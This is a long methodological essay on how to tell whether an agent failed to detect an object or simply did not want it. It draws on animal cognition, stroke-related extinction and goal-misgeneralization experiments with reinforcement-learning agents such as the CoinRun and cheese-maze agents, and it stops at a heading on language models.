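Sometimes an animal fails a test because its body doesn't suit the setup. In early experiments, gibbons did poorly at pulling in food tied to strings that lay on a flat surface, so they seemed less intelligent than other apes. In *A Study of Problem Solving by Gibbons* (1967), Benjamin Beck pointed out that gibbons' long fingers suit swinging from branches but make it hard to pick up something that lies flat. When he raised the strings so that the gibbons could grasp them, they pulled in the food. This shows that gibbons can solve the task, but it doesn't prove that their hands were the whole problem, because raising a string may also make it easier to see.

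A change of equipment also changed the conclusion about elephants, though by less than many retellings imply. In a mirror test, the experimenter marks an animal's head in a spot the animal can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches the mark. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants showed no sign of recognising themselves, although they did use a mirror to find hidden food. The food task was a partial positive control. It showed that the elephants could use a reflection to locate something, but they did not need a good view of their own heads to do it.

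Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss, in *Self-Recognition in an Asian Elephant* (2006), gave three elephants a mirror about 2.5 metres square that they could walk up to and touch. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched a visible mark on her head and did not touch an invisible one. The invisible mark was a negative control to check whether she was responding to the feel of the paint.

Two of the three elephants did not touch the mark even with the larger mirror, though people sometimes tell this story as if a big enough mirror was all elephants needed to recognise themselves. These two may not have recognised themselves, or they may not have minded the paint, since elephants regularly cover themselves in mud and dust. The 1989 study also used different elephants and gave them different access to the mirror, so we can't tell how much the mirror's size mattered.

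### Apes and children

Researchers often compare apes with children to find out which abilities are unique to humans. In *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2019), David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argue that many of these comparisons confuse species with upbringing. The children usually come from Western families who have pointed things out to them and talked and played with them since birth. The apes have often grown up in captivity with little of this, and the experimenters test them with different procedures. Any of these differences could produce a gap in the scores.

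Small differences in procedure can matter. MacLean and Hare (2015) tested whether sanctuary chimpanzees and bonobos would use a person's pointing to choose between two pieces of food. When the person held a pointing finger about 25 centimetres from one piece, the apes chose that piece 57 per cent of the time, which was slightly but significantly above chance. When the person pointed with a hand held in front of the chest, the apes chose the indicated piece 49 per cent of the time. Human surrogate mothers had raised most of these apes for several years, and MacLean and Hare note that this may have affected how the apes responded to people's gestures.

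Boesch (2012) objects to captivity itself, which he describes as so safe and unchallenging that it makes social development less demanding. In 2008, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call had answered an earlier version of his criticism by arguing that apes raised by humans tend, if anything, to show more advanced skills than other apes, and that comparisons with children routinely include control procedures. A large comparison by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in 2007 gives them some support. Chimpanzees did about as well as two-year-old children on problems about objects and quantities, but worse on social ones. If captivity or strange surroundings had held the chimpanzees back generally, they should have done worse on both.

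This does not fully answer Leavens and colleagues. The social problems required the apes to interact with a human experimenter, so growing up with little human company could have lowered their scores on those problems in particular. Testing apes and children with similar experience of people would address this objection better than adding more problems to the test.

Prosocial choices raise the same difficulty. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023) re-examines a widely cited experiment that seemed to show that young children, unlike chimpanzees, prefer to feed a partner as well as themselves. The 18-month-olds chose at random. The two-year-olds fed the partner only if she said she wanted the food, which no chimpanzee partner can do in words, and they may simply have been doing what an adult asked.

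Burkart and Rueth came closer to equal treatment. They copied their set-up from an experiment on marmosets, which are small monkeys, did not tell the children to share, and kept the nursery teachers out of the room. But unlike the marmosets, many children in the pilot trials were reluctant to enter the playpens, so an adult had to get in first and show them how to pull the tray.

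## People who detect an object alone but miss it beside another

After a stroke on the right side of the brain, some people notice a finger moving on their left but miss the same movement if a finger on their right moves at the same time. Neurologists call this extinction. It is a problem for the single-option test because someone with extinction could pass the test with an object and then miss that object beside another, even though they want it just as much.

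### The bedside test

In *The neuroanatomy of visual extinction following right hemisphere brain damage*, Sperber, Wiesen and colleagues (2024) analysed 108 patients whom clinicians had tested within a week of a first stroke. The examiner moved a finger on the patient's left ten times, a finger on the right ten times and both together ten times, and the patient had to detect each movement. In the eight patients who had lost part of their visual field, the examiner kept the movements within the part that still worked.

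The study included only patients who detected at least 90 per cent of single finger movements on the left. When both fingers moved, 66 patients never missed the one on the left. The other 42 missed it on 65 per cent of trials on average, and some missed it every time.

These patients had no reason to favour the right-hand finger. They were free to report both, whereas an agent that takes one of two objects has to leave the other, at least for a while. An observer who treated their reports as choices would wrongly conclude that they preferred fingers on the right.

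The review *Visuospatial Neglect* reports extinction in 24 per cent of patients with damage to the right hemisphere. Extinction often occurs with neglect, in which a patient fails to notice or explore one side even when there is nothing on the other. A patient with neglect may therefore fail a single-option test that a patient with extinction alone would pass.

Most researchers explain extinction as a competition for limited attention in which brain damage puts one side at a disadvantage. Which object a patient misses depends on where the objects are relative to each other as well as to the body. According to *Spatial neglect*, patients can miss the item further to the left even when it lies in the right half of space. Sperber and colleagues describe extinction as an exaggeration of the difficulty healthy people have attending to several things at once. If so, a milder form could affect subjects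 with no damage. Language models, for instance, sometimes fail at a subtask inside a larger task even though they can do it by itself.

### Objects that patients match but cannot name

A patient who misses an object may still have processed much of it. Volpe, LeDoux and Gazzaniga (1979) showed patients two stimuli at once, one on each side, and asked whether they were the same or different. The patients answered accurately even when they could not identify the left one, and sometimes they denied that anything was on that side.

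That study had only four patients, all with tumours. *Levels of processing for visual stimuli in an "extinguished" field* (1992) describes a later patient, E.M., whose right temporal lobe had been partly removed to prevent seizures. She could name a photographed object on either side when it appeared alone for 150 milliseconds. When two appeared together, she often could not name the left one, yet she could judge whether both had the same name. She did better than chance even when the two objects were of the same kind but looked different, so she was not just comparing outlines.

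Brain scans give similar evidence without relying on a matching task. *Neural correlates of consciousness* describes a patient in whom a face on the left activated a brain area that responds to faces, even when the patient did not see it. When the patient did see the face, the frontal and parietal areas of the undamaged hemisphere were more active.

Detection therefore involves more than one step, and some steps can happen without the others. If an experimenter found a signal for "coin" inside an artificial agent as it ran past a coin to reach something else, the signal would show that the image had registered, but not that the agent could use the signal to steer towards the coin at that moment.

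### Two halves of a square

The arrangement of the objects can matter as much as their number. In 1997 Jason Mattingley, Greg Davis and Jon Driver tested a patient, V.R., with four discs at the corners of a square. A quarter of each disc briefly disappeared on the left, on the right, on both sides or not at all, and V.R. had to say where the gaps were. When the gaps faced outwards, V.R. often missed those on the left if there were also gaps on the right. When all four gaps faced inwards, which would make most people see an illusory square over the discs, V.R. showed no sign of extinction.

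Conci, Böbel and colleagues (2009), in *Preattentive surface and contour grouping in Kanizsa figures*, repeated the test with seven patients. They first adjusted how long the gaps stayed on the screen so that each patient would detect about 85 per cent of gaps that appeared only on the left. The patients needed 409 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 for healthy people.

In the experiment, patients detected 72 per cent of gaps that appeared only on the left. When gaps appeared on both sides without forming a shape, detection on the left fell to an average of 31 per cent of each patient's usual level. It rose to an average of 120 per cent of that level when the gaps formed a square. Patients differed widely when the gaps did not form a shape; one missed every left-hand gap, while another kept 83 per cent of his usual level.

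Guessing is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. A patient who saw half a square on the right and guessed that the other half was there would also have reported gaps on both sides when they were only on the right. Across the experiment, the patients got 83 per cent of those trials correct.

The grouped and ungrouped displays had the same number of discs and gaps, in the same places. An experimenter who added a second object to a positive control could miss an extinction-like problem if the two objects formed one shape. The experimenter could also exaggerate the problem, because extinction gets worse when two separate stimuli share the feature that the patient has to report.

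### Paying patients to look left

Motivation may play a part in extinction and neglect, along with perception and attention. In 1985 the neurologist Marsel Mesulam reported that a patient with neglect detected more targets when each one earned a penny.

In *Harnessing Motivation to Alleviate Neglect*, Russell, Li and Malhotra (2013) review a larger test of this idea that they helped run with ten patients. The patients searched one page for pictures of £1 coins, having been told that each would earn them £1, and a similar page for metal buttons that earned nothing. The promise alone made no difference. When the patients returned on another day, after being paid, they found significantly more coins than before, including on the left, but no more buttons. Practice or natural recovery should have improved both searches. The two patients who did not respond to the reward had damage to the striatum,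 a brain area involved in processing rewards.

Li, Bentley and colleagues, in *Reward Sensitivity Predicts Dopaminergic Response in Spatial Neglect*, found a smaller effect in nine patients, who marked an average of 37.7 coins and 35.3 buttons. The improvement was not specific to the left side. The researchers also gave the patients levodopa, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, the chemical missing in Salamone's rats. Patients found 37.9 buttons after the drug and 32.7 after a placebo, but the drug did not change how many coins they found.

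Russell and colleagues give two ways reward could help. It could make patients direct their attention more deliberately, in which case they could probably have found the extra targets without it, and they missed the coins partly for lack of motivation. Or it could make the coins stand out more, in which case the misses were a matter of perception, and motivation changed what patients were able to find.

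At least some of the effect does not seem to depend on deliberate strategy. In Neppi-Mòdona, Sirovich and colleagues' *Following the gold trail*, 15 patients with neglect and 16 healthy people looked for gold nuggets under 48 pictures of stones. They touched 20 stones in each of seven rounds. In the middle five rounds, a computer made nuggets more likely wherever the player had searched least in the round before. Both groups shifted their search towards the nuggets, largely without realising that they had moved. The patients neglected the left less when their favourite areas, mostly on the right, stopped yielding nuggets.

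There is some evidence for extinction itself, though from very few people. Russell and colleagues describe three patients who identified more targets on the affected side while listening to music they liked. In another patient, extinction became less severe for images the patient had learned to associate with something unpleasant.

These results complicate a test suggested earlier, in which the CoinRun agent needs a coin to open a gate. If the agent fetches the coin, it may have noticed the coin partly because the coin had become useful.

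### Keeping the second object and removing its value

Compared with the choice test, a single-option test removes both the reason to go elsewhere and the other object from view. A better control removes only the reason. It keeps everything else the subject has to deal with in the choice test, including a competing object, but gives the subject no reason to prefer that object. The rat experiments with identical barriers in both arms followed the same principle.

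Suppose designers trained an agent to fetch coins, and it leaves them whenever there is a gem nearby. The experimenter could build a maze with four equally long passages leading from the centre and record which passage the agent enters first. There are four conditions:

1. A coin alone.
2. A coin and a grey block, which is as large and as bright as the gem but has never earned the agent anything.
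3. A coin and a gem.
4. A gem alone.

The objects should change passages from trial to trial. The chance baseline is then 25 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent it would be with only two passages. The experimenter should also test the block alone to check that the agent enters the block's passage no more often than chance, because if the agent likes grey blocks, the second condition is another choice test.

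In the table, "high" means well above chance and "low" means at or below it. The first three columns give how often the agent goes to the coin first, and the fourth gives how often it goes to the gem.

| Coin alone | Coin and block | Coin and gem | Gem alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | High | The agent ranks gems above coins |
| High | Low | Low | High | A second object stops the agent from pursuing the coin |
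| Low | Low | Low | High | The agent is indifferent to coins, or cannot detect or reach them |
| High | High | Low | Low | The gem disrupts the agent without attracting it |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The agent may be lost, or the maze may be too hard |

The single-option test and the choice test alone cannot distinguish the first row from the second. The earlier probability calculation has the same gap, because it assumed that an agent able to fetch a lone coin could also fetch one beside a competing object. The second row resembles extinction and leaves open which object the agent would prefer if it could deal with both.

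Real results will often fall between the rows. Suppose the agent goes to the coin first on 90 per cent of trials when it is alone, 60 per cent when it is beside the block and 10 per cent when it is beside the gem. The total drop is 80 percentage points:

90 − 10 = (90 − 60) + (60 − 10) = 30 + 50

The presence of any second object accounts for 30 points. The other 50 come from something specific to the gem, which may be the agent's preference for it. Without the block, the experimenter would have attributed all 80 points to preference. The experimenter should also decide beforehand how large a drop counts as a failure. *The role of prestimulus activity in visual extinction* used such a rule for a stroke patient, who had to miss more than 30 per cent of left-hand events when there were two events but fewer than 20 per cent when there was only one.

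The gem-alone condition has a counterpart in research on stroke. Sperber and colleagues gave 39 of their patients a computer test in which they had to name shapes on the left, the right or both sides, and calculated an extinction index, where P is the proportion correct:

I = (P(left alone) − P(left, with both)) − (P(right alone) − P(right, with both))

If a patient's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on the left but only from 0.95 to 0.9 on the right, the index is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. If the score on the right also falls by 0.5, the index is zero, because the patient has trouble with two shapes in general, not the left one in particular. The formula does not apply directly to the maze, because an agent that goes to the gem first cannot also go to the coin first. Letting the agent collect both objects would not solve this. Once it has taken the gem, the coin is alone again, and an agent with an extinction-like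 problem could go back for it just as readily as one that ranked the coin second.

### When the rival's pull is part of the goal

The grey block may not compete for the agent's attention as strongly as the gem does, even if the two are equally large and bright. Neppi-Mòdona and colleagues cite experiments in which objects that had once earned healthy people a reward captured their attention and interfered with a later task to which the objects were irrelevant. *How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention* reports that reward can have this effect even when people learned the association without being aware of it. Training with gems could similarly make an agent respond to them so strongly that it loses track of the coin. The agent would then match the first row of the table without having compared the two objects.

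One could reply that this is no problem, because responding strongly to gems is part of having gems as a goal. A hungry person notices food before anything else, and nobody would say that they fail to perceive the rest of the room. If goals are defined only by behaviour, as in Langosco and colleagues' first definition, it doesn't matter whether the agent weighed up the coin or never registered it.

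That seems right for some purposes, such as predicting what the agent will do in mazes with gems. But the experiments on healthy people show that an object can keep drawing attention after there is no longer any reason to pursue it. The formerly rewarded objects distracted people who were trying to do something else, and it would be odd to say that those people had the goal of looking at them. The distinction between attention and goals also matters to anyone who requires, as Shah and colleagues do, that an agent with a wrong goal be capable of the intended one in the same situation.

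An experimenter can test for this by putting the gem behind a transparent wall, where the agent can see it but not reach it. The gem then looks much the same as it did in the choice test. If the agent takes the coin, it can pursue coins even with a gem in view, so the best explanation of its choice when it could reach both is that it prefers the gem.

If the agent presses against the wall and ignores the coin, it may not understand that the wall is solid. The experimenter can check this by putting the gem behind a wall the agent can go around. An agent that takes the detour understands something about walls. If it still ignores the coin when there is no way around, the unreachable gem is interfering with its pursuit of coins.

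## Reinforcement-learning agents that passed by their target

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. For the tests, they moved the coin only to places that the character could reach. They did not directly test whether the agent could recognise the coin in its new place and navigate to it, but some of their checks are relevant to this question, and other researchers have since added more.

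### Making the coin invisible

To get a chance baseline for CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would collect a coin it could not see. They then counted the levels in which the agent missed a visible coin and went on to the end. This happened less often than with an invisible coin, even for an agent that had trained only with coins at the far right.

Perhaps the agent could detect some coins in unfamiliar places and was slightly drawn to them. But the count includes only levels in which the agent reached the end, so it would also fall if seeing a misplaced coin made the agent more likely to die or get stuck. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents as their measure of lost ability, but only on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. Good scores on those levels show that the agent can run, jump and dodge, but not that it can recognise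 a coin on a ledge halfway along or climb up to it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might not recognise a coin away from the end of a level.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found no sign that the agents were attracted to the coin. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Both findings may be correct, since Shah's agents were trained with a different method and had memory, which Langosco's lacked. Shah's result doesn't show whether the agents were indifferent to coins or failed to pick them out.

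When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, the resulting agents ran past it far less often. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the last fifth of each training level, and their agents then found coins anywhere. These results show that networks of this kind can learn to find coins in odd places, but they are only indirect evidence of what an agent without such training could do.

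### Looking inside the CoinRun network

The network has two outputs. The policy chooses the next move, and the critic estimates the reward still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

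The comparison at the end of the level is the most informative, because the agent had met a coin there in every training level. The critic did not respond to coins even there, which suggests that it never learned to rely on them, since the wall was just as good a sign that reward was near. If it had responded to coins there but not elsewhere, the problem would probably have been recognising them in new surroundings. The network may detect coins without using them, or it may never have learned to tell them from the background. In the second case, the agent would be both indifferent to coins and unable to find them, and a repair would have to address both problems.

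This evidence concerns the critic, and the policy can behave differently. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, looked for coins inside another CoinRun network, which Jacob Hilton and colleagues had published along with tools for studying it. Hilton's team had found a feature, meaning a pattern of activity in the network, that responded to coins. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis with coins in random places, they found several features that responded to coins, some of them only in combination with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins regardless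 of the surroundings. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network behaved like their own, running past misplaced coins unless it happened to hit them.

In a comment on the post, Hilton said that if a misplaced coin contributes less to the critic's estimate, this could be because the early part of the network responds to the coin less or because the later part gives that response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of both. The first is roughly a failure to recognise the coin and the second is roughly indifference to it, so measuring them separately could distinguish the two without relying on the agent's behaviour.

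Hilton also noted that the network was trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from a later version that lacks some grey squares in the top left of the picture. Some of the change in how the network detected coins may therefore be due to the change of game. He still had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. This description fits the agent's behaviour, but it would fit an agent that could not see coins equally well.

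### Stuck at the wall with a coin behind it

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with misplaced coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. For comparison, they wrote a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

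That seems plausible, but the crude policy is a worse baseline than the trained agent run with an invisible coin. The crude policy differs from the trained agent in two ways, since it ignores coins and is also worse at staying alive. Making the coin invisible would change only what the trained agent can see.

Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the agent ran past the coin, reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin still in view behind the agent. If the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level, it had done so, and only the coin was left to pursue. The level had accidentally become a single-option test, which the agent failed by not going back for the coin.

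The failure makes it less likely that the agent merely ranks coins below the end of the level. As in the earlier calculation, indifference and inability remain equally likely, since the agent would keep jumping in either case. Counting the jumps doesn't help distinguish them. If the agent has no memory, like Langosco's, it chooses each move from the current picture alone, so hundreds of jumps in the same spot provide little more evidence than one.

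In the same level, an agent trained with ACE, an algorithm from the company Aligned AI, went back for the coin. This shows that the layout allows the character to get from the wall to the coin. But the ACE agent had trained for a further 100,000 steps on levels with misplaced coins. It received no actual reward there and relied on its own estimate of what had earned reward before, which a person had chosen from two candidates. During that training it may have learned to recognise coins in odd places, or to turn round and walk left.

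Even the ACE agent collected the coin in only 71.70 per cent of levels, so some of the coins that the standard agent missed were probably hard to get for an agent that was looking for them. Attributing all of the standard agent's misses to a wrong goal would be an exaggeration.

### Why a habit is harder to remove than an object

The wall may not have removed the competition. Langosco's agent went through the permeable wall every time, which suggests a rule of moving right rather than of reaching the end. An agent with that rule would still be trying to move right when it met a solid wall, so it could ignore the coin behind the agent because it ranked coins below moving right. The supposed single-option test would then still be a choice between moving right and getting the coin.

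Every CoinRun level has a right-hand side, and blocking the way does not stop the agent from trying to move right. If the controls for moving right were disabled, the agent would probably still press them. Mirroring the level would show it images unlike any it had trained on.

The experimenter can instead leave the habit in place and measure whether the coin weakens it. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every possible move. The experimenter can take the picture of the agent at the wall with the coin behind it, erase the coin, and compare the probabilities of moving left. Suppose the probability is 2 per cent without the coin and 6 per cent with it. The agent would still nearly always jump at the wall, but the coin would have tripled its chance of turning back, which would be good evidence that it can detect the coin and is weakly drawn to it. If the probabilities don't differ,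 the agent could be either indifferent to the coin or unable to pursue it. Hu and Frank's method of comparing the probabilities of two sentences can also detect a tendency too weak to show in the final answer.

### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In the tests, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach it. It seemed to have learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

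The paper reports no trials with the red line alone, so the agent may have preferred the gem, had no interest in the red line, or been unable to detect it. The gem would have been easy to remove, unlike the right-hand side of a CoinRun level.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found reason to suspect that the agent had trouble detecting objects. The program shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

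To see how much this could matter, suppose an agent likes both objects equally and each vanishes independently of the other. Both will be visible in 40 per cent of mazes, only the gem in another 40, only the line in 10 and neither in 10. If the agent goes to whatever it can see, and otherwise reaches either object first equally often, its rate of choosing the gem will be:

20 + 40 + 0 + 5 = 65 per cent

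An agent with no preference could therefore seem to have a moderate one. Vanishing lines are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 89 per cent is well above 65 per cent. On the same assumptions, the red line would have been the only visible object in about ten of the 102 trials. The researchers could use those trials as a small single-option test without collecting new data.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the problem by building simpler five-by-five mazes with no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents to find a yellow line and tested each on 1,000 mazes. As a baseline, they paired the yellow line with an invisible object, which agents stepped on first about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

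Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had learned to go by colour alone, a green line should have been no more attractive than a red one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store pictures. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has full red and green but no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red numbers or the green ones. A red line has no green. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the green numbers can't detect a red line, so it will go to the yellow gem. An observer would see a preference for yellow, even though the agent in effect had only one option.

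To test this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. That supports the explanation, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

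Their measure of ability would not show whether an agent could detect red lines. They judged whether an agent was still competent by how quickly it reached an object, which took about four steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Reaching either object ended the trial, so an agent that could not detect the red line could still earn a perfect score by going to the gem. A stricter test would pair the red line with an invisible object. An agent that could detect the line and wanted it should still take about four steps.

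The 100 agents in each group had the same training except for the random numbers that set their initial weights and their training mazes, yet some preferred the line and others the gem. In another group of 512 agents, trained to find a white line, one agent did worse than random movement when both test objects were lines in a single pure colour. A control on one agent is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both have the same design and training. Experimenters should run the control on the agent whose behaviour they want to explain.

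### A mouse that takes the cheese most of the time

In their other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with cheese in the top-right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a larger area around the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, trained with the cheese in a five-by-five-square area.

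They tested the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, sometimes when the cheese was outside the training area. So it can recognise cheese in unfamiliar places and get to it, even when it could go to the corner instead. This is better evidence of its ability than a success by another agent with different training.

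It is harder to explain why the mouse leaves the cheese in the remaining mazes. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict, with 82.4 per cent accuracy, whether it would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to reach it when the cheese was a short straight-line distance from the fork, even after they allowed for the length of the path. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues.

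However, distance could also affect how well the network detects cheese. It may respond less to cheese that is far from the fork, or far from the corner where cheese appeared in training. An agent whose goals change and an agent that detects cheese unreliably could therefore make the same choices.

Evidence from inside the network makes it less likely that the mouse completely failed to detect the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location, and editing their activity often sent the mouse to a different place. But as with the stroke patient whose brain responded to a face they did not see, a signal inside the network does not prove that the agent could act on it at that moment.

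An earlier post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, includes a maze in which the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the top-right corner. Distance can't explain that failure. An experimenter could wall off the route to the corner and see whether the mouse turned back for the cheese. This would be easier than removing a habit of moving right, but other tendencies might still compete with going to the cheese, because in some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

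### Keys, shields and partners

Other well-known examples differ in whether the agent ever showed the ability it failed to use. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

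This agent could open chests, since it did so in the same mazes. But it may not have been able to tell when it had enough keys, an ability it never needed in training. An experimenter could check by removing the spare keys as soon as the agent held one for each remaining chest. If it then went straight to the chests, the spare keys had been drawing it away from them.

The agent also sometimes spent the rest of a trial trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. This looks like a failure of recognition, so counting those trials as evidence of a preference for keys would mix the two kinds of failure that the experiment was meant to separate.

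In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. Each shield destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and ended up with fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

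The agents trained on short episodes could collect apples, and they still collected some after the monsters were gone. Comparing them with agents trained for longer shows how many apples were available, but not whether the first agents could detect that shields had become useless. Removing the shields once the monsters were gone would test whether the first agents could collect apples as fast as the others, though it would not show whether they had detected the monsters' absence.

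In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, the evidence of the agent's ability comes from its own later behavior. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. It first learned to chop so well that it wiped out nearly all the trees, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period of very low reward. Because it kept learning in the meantime, its later restraint does not show that it could have managed the trees sustainably at the start.

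The evidence of ability is weaker still for the agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres, which Shah and colleagues call the Cultural Transmission example. The partner sometimes disappeared during training, and the agent learned to remember the order it had been shown. This shows that the agent could visit spheres in the correct order after a demonstration, but when the partner was wrong, it needed to notice the penalties and find the order by trial and error.

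Shah and colleagues argue that the agent should, in principle, be able to work out the order easily, because its observations include its past rewards. But it may be unable to use this information. The obvious control is to put the agent in a new world without a partner and see whether it can work out the order, though an agent that passed might still be unable to do so with a partner in view. Shah and colleagues also paired the agent with a partner that moved at random. This is closer to the grey block in the four-condition design described earlier, but a random partner can still mislead an agent that has learned to follow.

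### Cheese in the corner and cheese on a dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked more explicitly that their agents had the wrong goal and had not lost their abilities. One environment was a version of the cheese maze, with the corner now at the top left. They first measured how well the mouse did when the cheese was in that corner. Then they put the cheese elsewhere and measured how often the mouse reached the corner, treating the corner as the rewarded target.

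The mice did well on the first test. On the second, they tended to reach the corner more often under the same training conditions that made them miss the cheese. So they could still find their way around the new mazes, and general confusion did not explain why they missed the cheese.

But neither test requires the mouse to recognise cheese. A mouse that always heads for the top left would score perfectly on both. This is a serious gap for mice that had trained only with cheese there. The program gives the network a separate grid that marks the position of the cheese, so shrinking cannot make the cheese vanish. But if the mark was in the corner throughout training, training did not require the network to learn what it meant anywhere else.

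Some of the mice had trained with a few misplaced pieces of cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one mouse from each training condition in 122 copies of the same maze, with the cheese in a different place each time. Some mice reached the cheese in most places but had "blind spots" where they did not. Like the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, these mice could pursue cheese outside the corner, but the results don't show whether they failed to detect it in the blind spots or had a stronger tendency to go elsewhere.

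Random walls made some of the mazes impossible to solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their results with those of mice that had trained only on misplaced cheese. In some versions of their adversarial training, a program also calculated the shortest path to the cheese. This calculation shows whether a route exists without relying on an agent to find it, so an experimenter could use it to discard impossible mazes before testing.

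In another of their environments, the researchers trained the mouse with cheese on a dish, then put the cheese and the dish in separate places. Mice that had seen few or no such separations tended to go to the dish, which ended the trial. To encourage this, the researchers had marked the dish's position in six identical grids and the cheese's in only one. The network could easily have learned to find only the dish. A maze with cheese and no dish would directly test whether it had also learned to find the cheese, and would be simple to build, because a dish, unlike a corner, can be left out.

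### Basic tasks before difficult ones

*The Animal-AI Environment* has a much larger set of controls. The 2023 version includes over 12,000 object-permanence tasks and over 260,000 basic tasks for interacting with the arena. In a typical object-permanence task, the program holds the agent still while a green ball, which earns reward, drops behind a wall. The agent then has to find it. An agent that cannot steer round a wall will fail, whether or not it understands that the ball still exists.

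*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* uses results from such tasks to estimate each agent's traits separately, including its vision, its navigation and any bias towards one side. An agent called Octopus succeeded only 22 per cent of the time and had an estimated navigation ability of 0.19, compared with about 4.8 for the leading agents. If Octopus failed to find a hidden ball, that would therefore be very weak evidence about whether it understands object permanence. Estimating side bias would also be useful for an agent like the one in CoinRun, because researchers could measure its tendency to go right and allow for it.

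The basic tasks are meant to test an agent's abilities rather than its goals, and their designers assume that it is trying to get the reward. If an agent passes the basic tasks and fails the harder ones, they can reasonably conclude that it lacks an ability. But an agent that ignored a visible ball in an empty arena might be indifferent to balls, and more tasks of the same kind would not reveal this. The 2023 version also has buttons and reward dispensers, so an experimenter could set up a task in which the agent needs the object it ignored to get something it already pursues.

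The table gives the most relevant control for each example and what it leaves untested.

| Study and example | Control | Step left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Invisible coin; critic's estimates with and without a coin | Recognising and reaching a coin away from the end |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | Invisible coin; other agents trained with scattered coins | The same, in the agent that ran past |
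| Armstrong and colleagues, CoinRun | Crude rightward policy; coin in view behind a stuck agent | Recognising the coin and turning back for it |
| Langosco and colleagues, gem and line | None with the red line alone | Detecting and recognising the red line |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek, gem and line | Invisible object; time taken to reach either object | Detecting the line, since reaching the gem also counts |
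| Mini and colleagues, cheese maze | Same agent reaches the cheese in other mazes | Acting on the cheese signal where it leaves the cheese |
| Langosco and colleagues, Keys and Chests | Same agent opens chests | Telling when it has enough keys |
| Shah and colleagues, Monster Gridworld | Same agent collects apples | Telling that shields have become useless |
| Shah and colleagues, Cultural Transmission | Same agent remembers an order it has seen | Finding the order by trial and error |
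| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, cheese in the corner | Scores with cheese in the corner; visits to the corner when cheese is elsewhere | Recognising cheese outside the corner, for mice that never trained with it there |
| *The Animal-AI Environment*, object permanence | Basic tasks that do not need object permanence | Whether an agent that fails the basic tasks is trying to get the reward |

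## Language models that could do a task and did not

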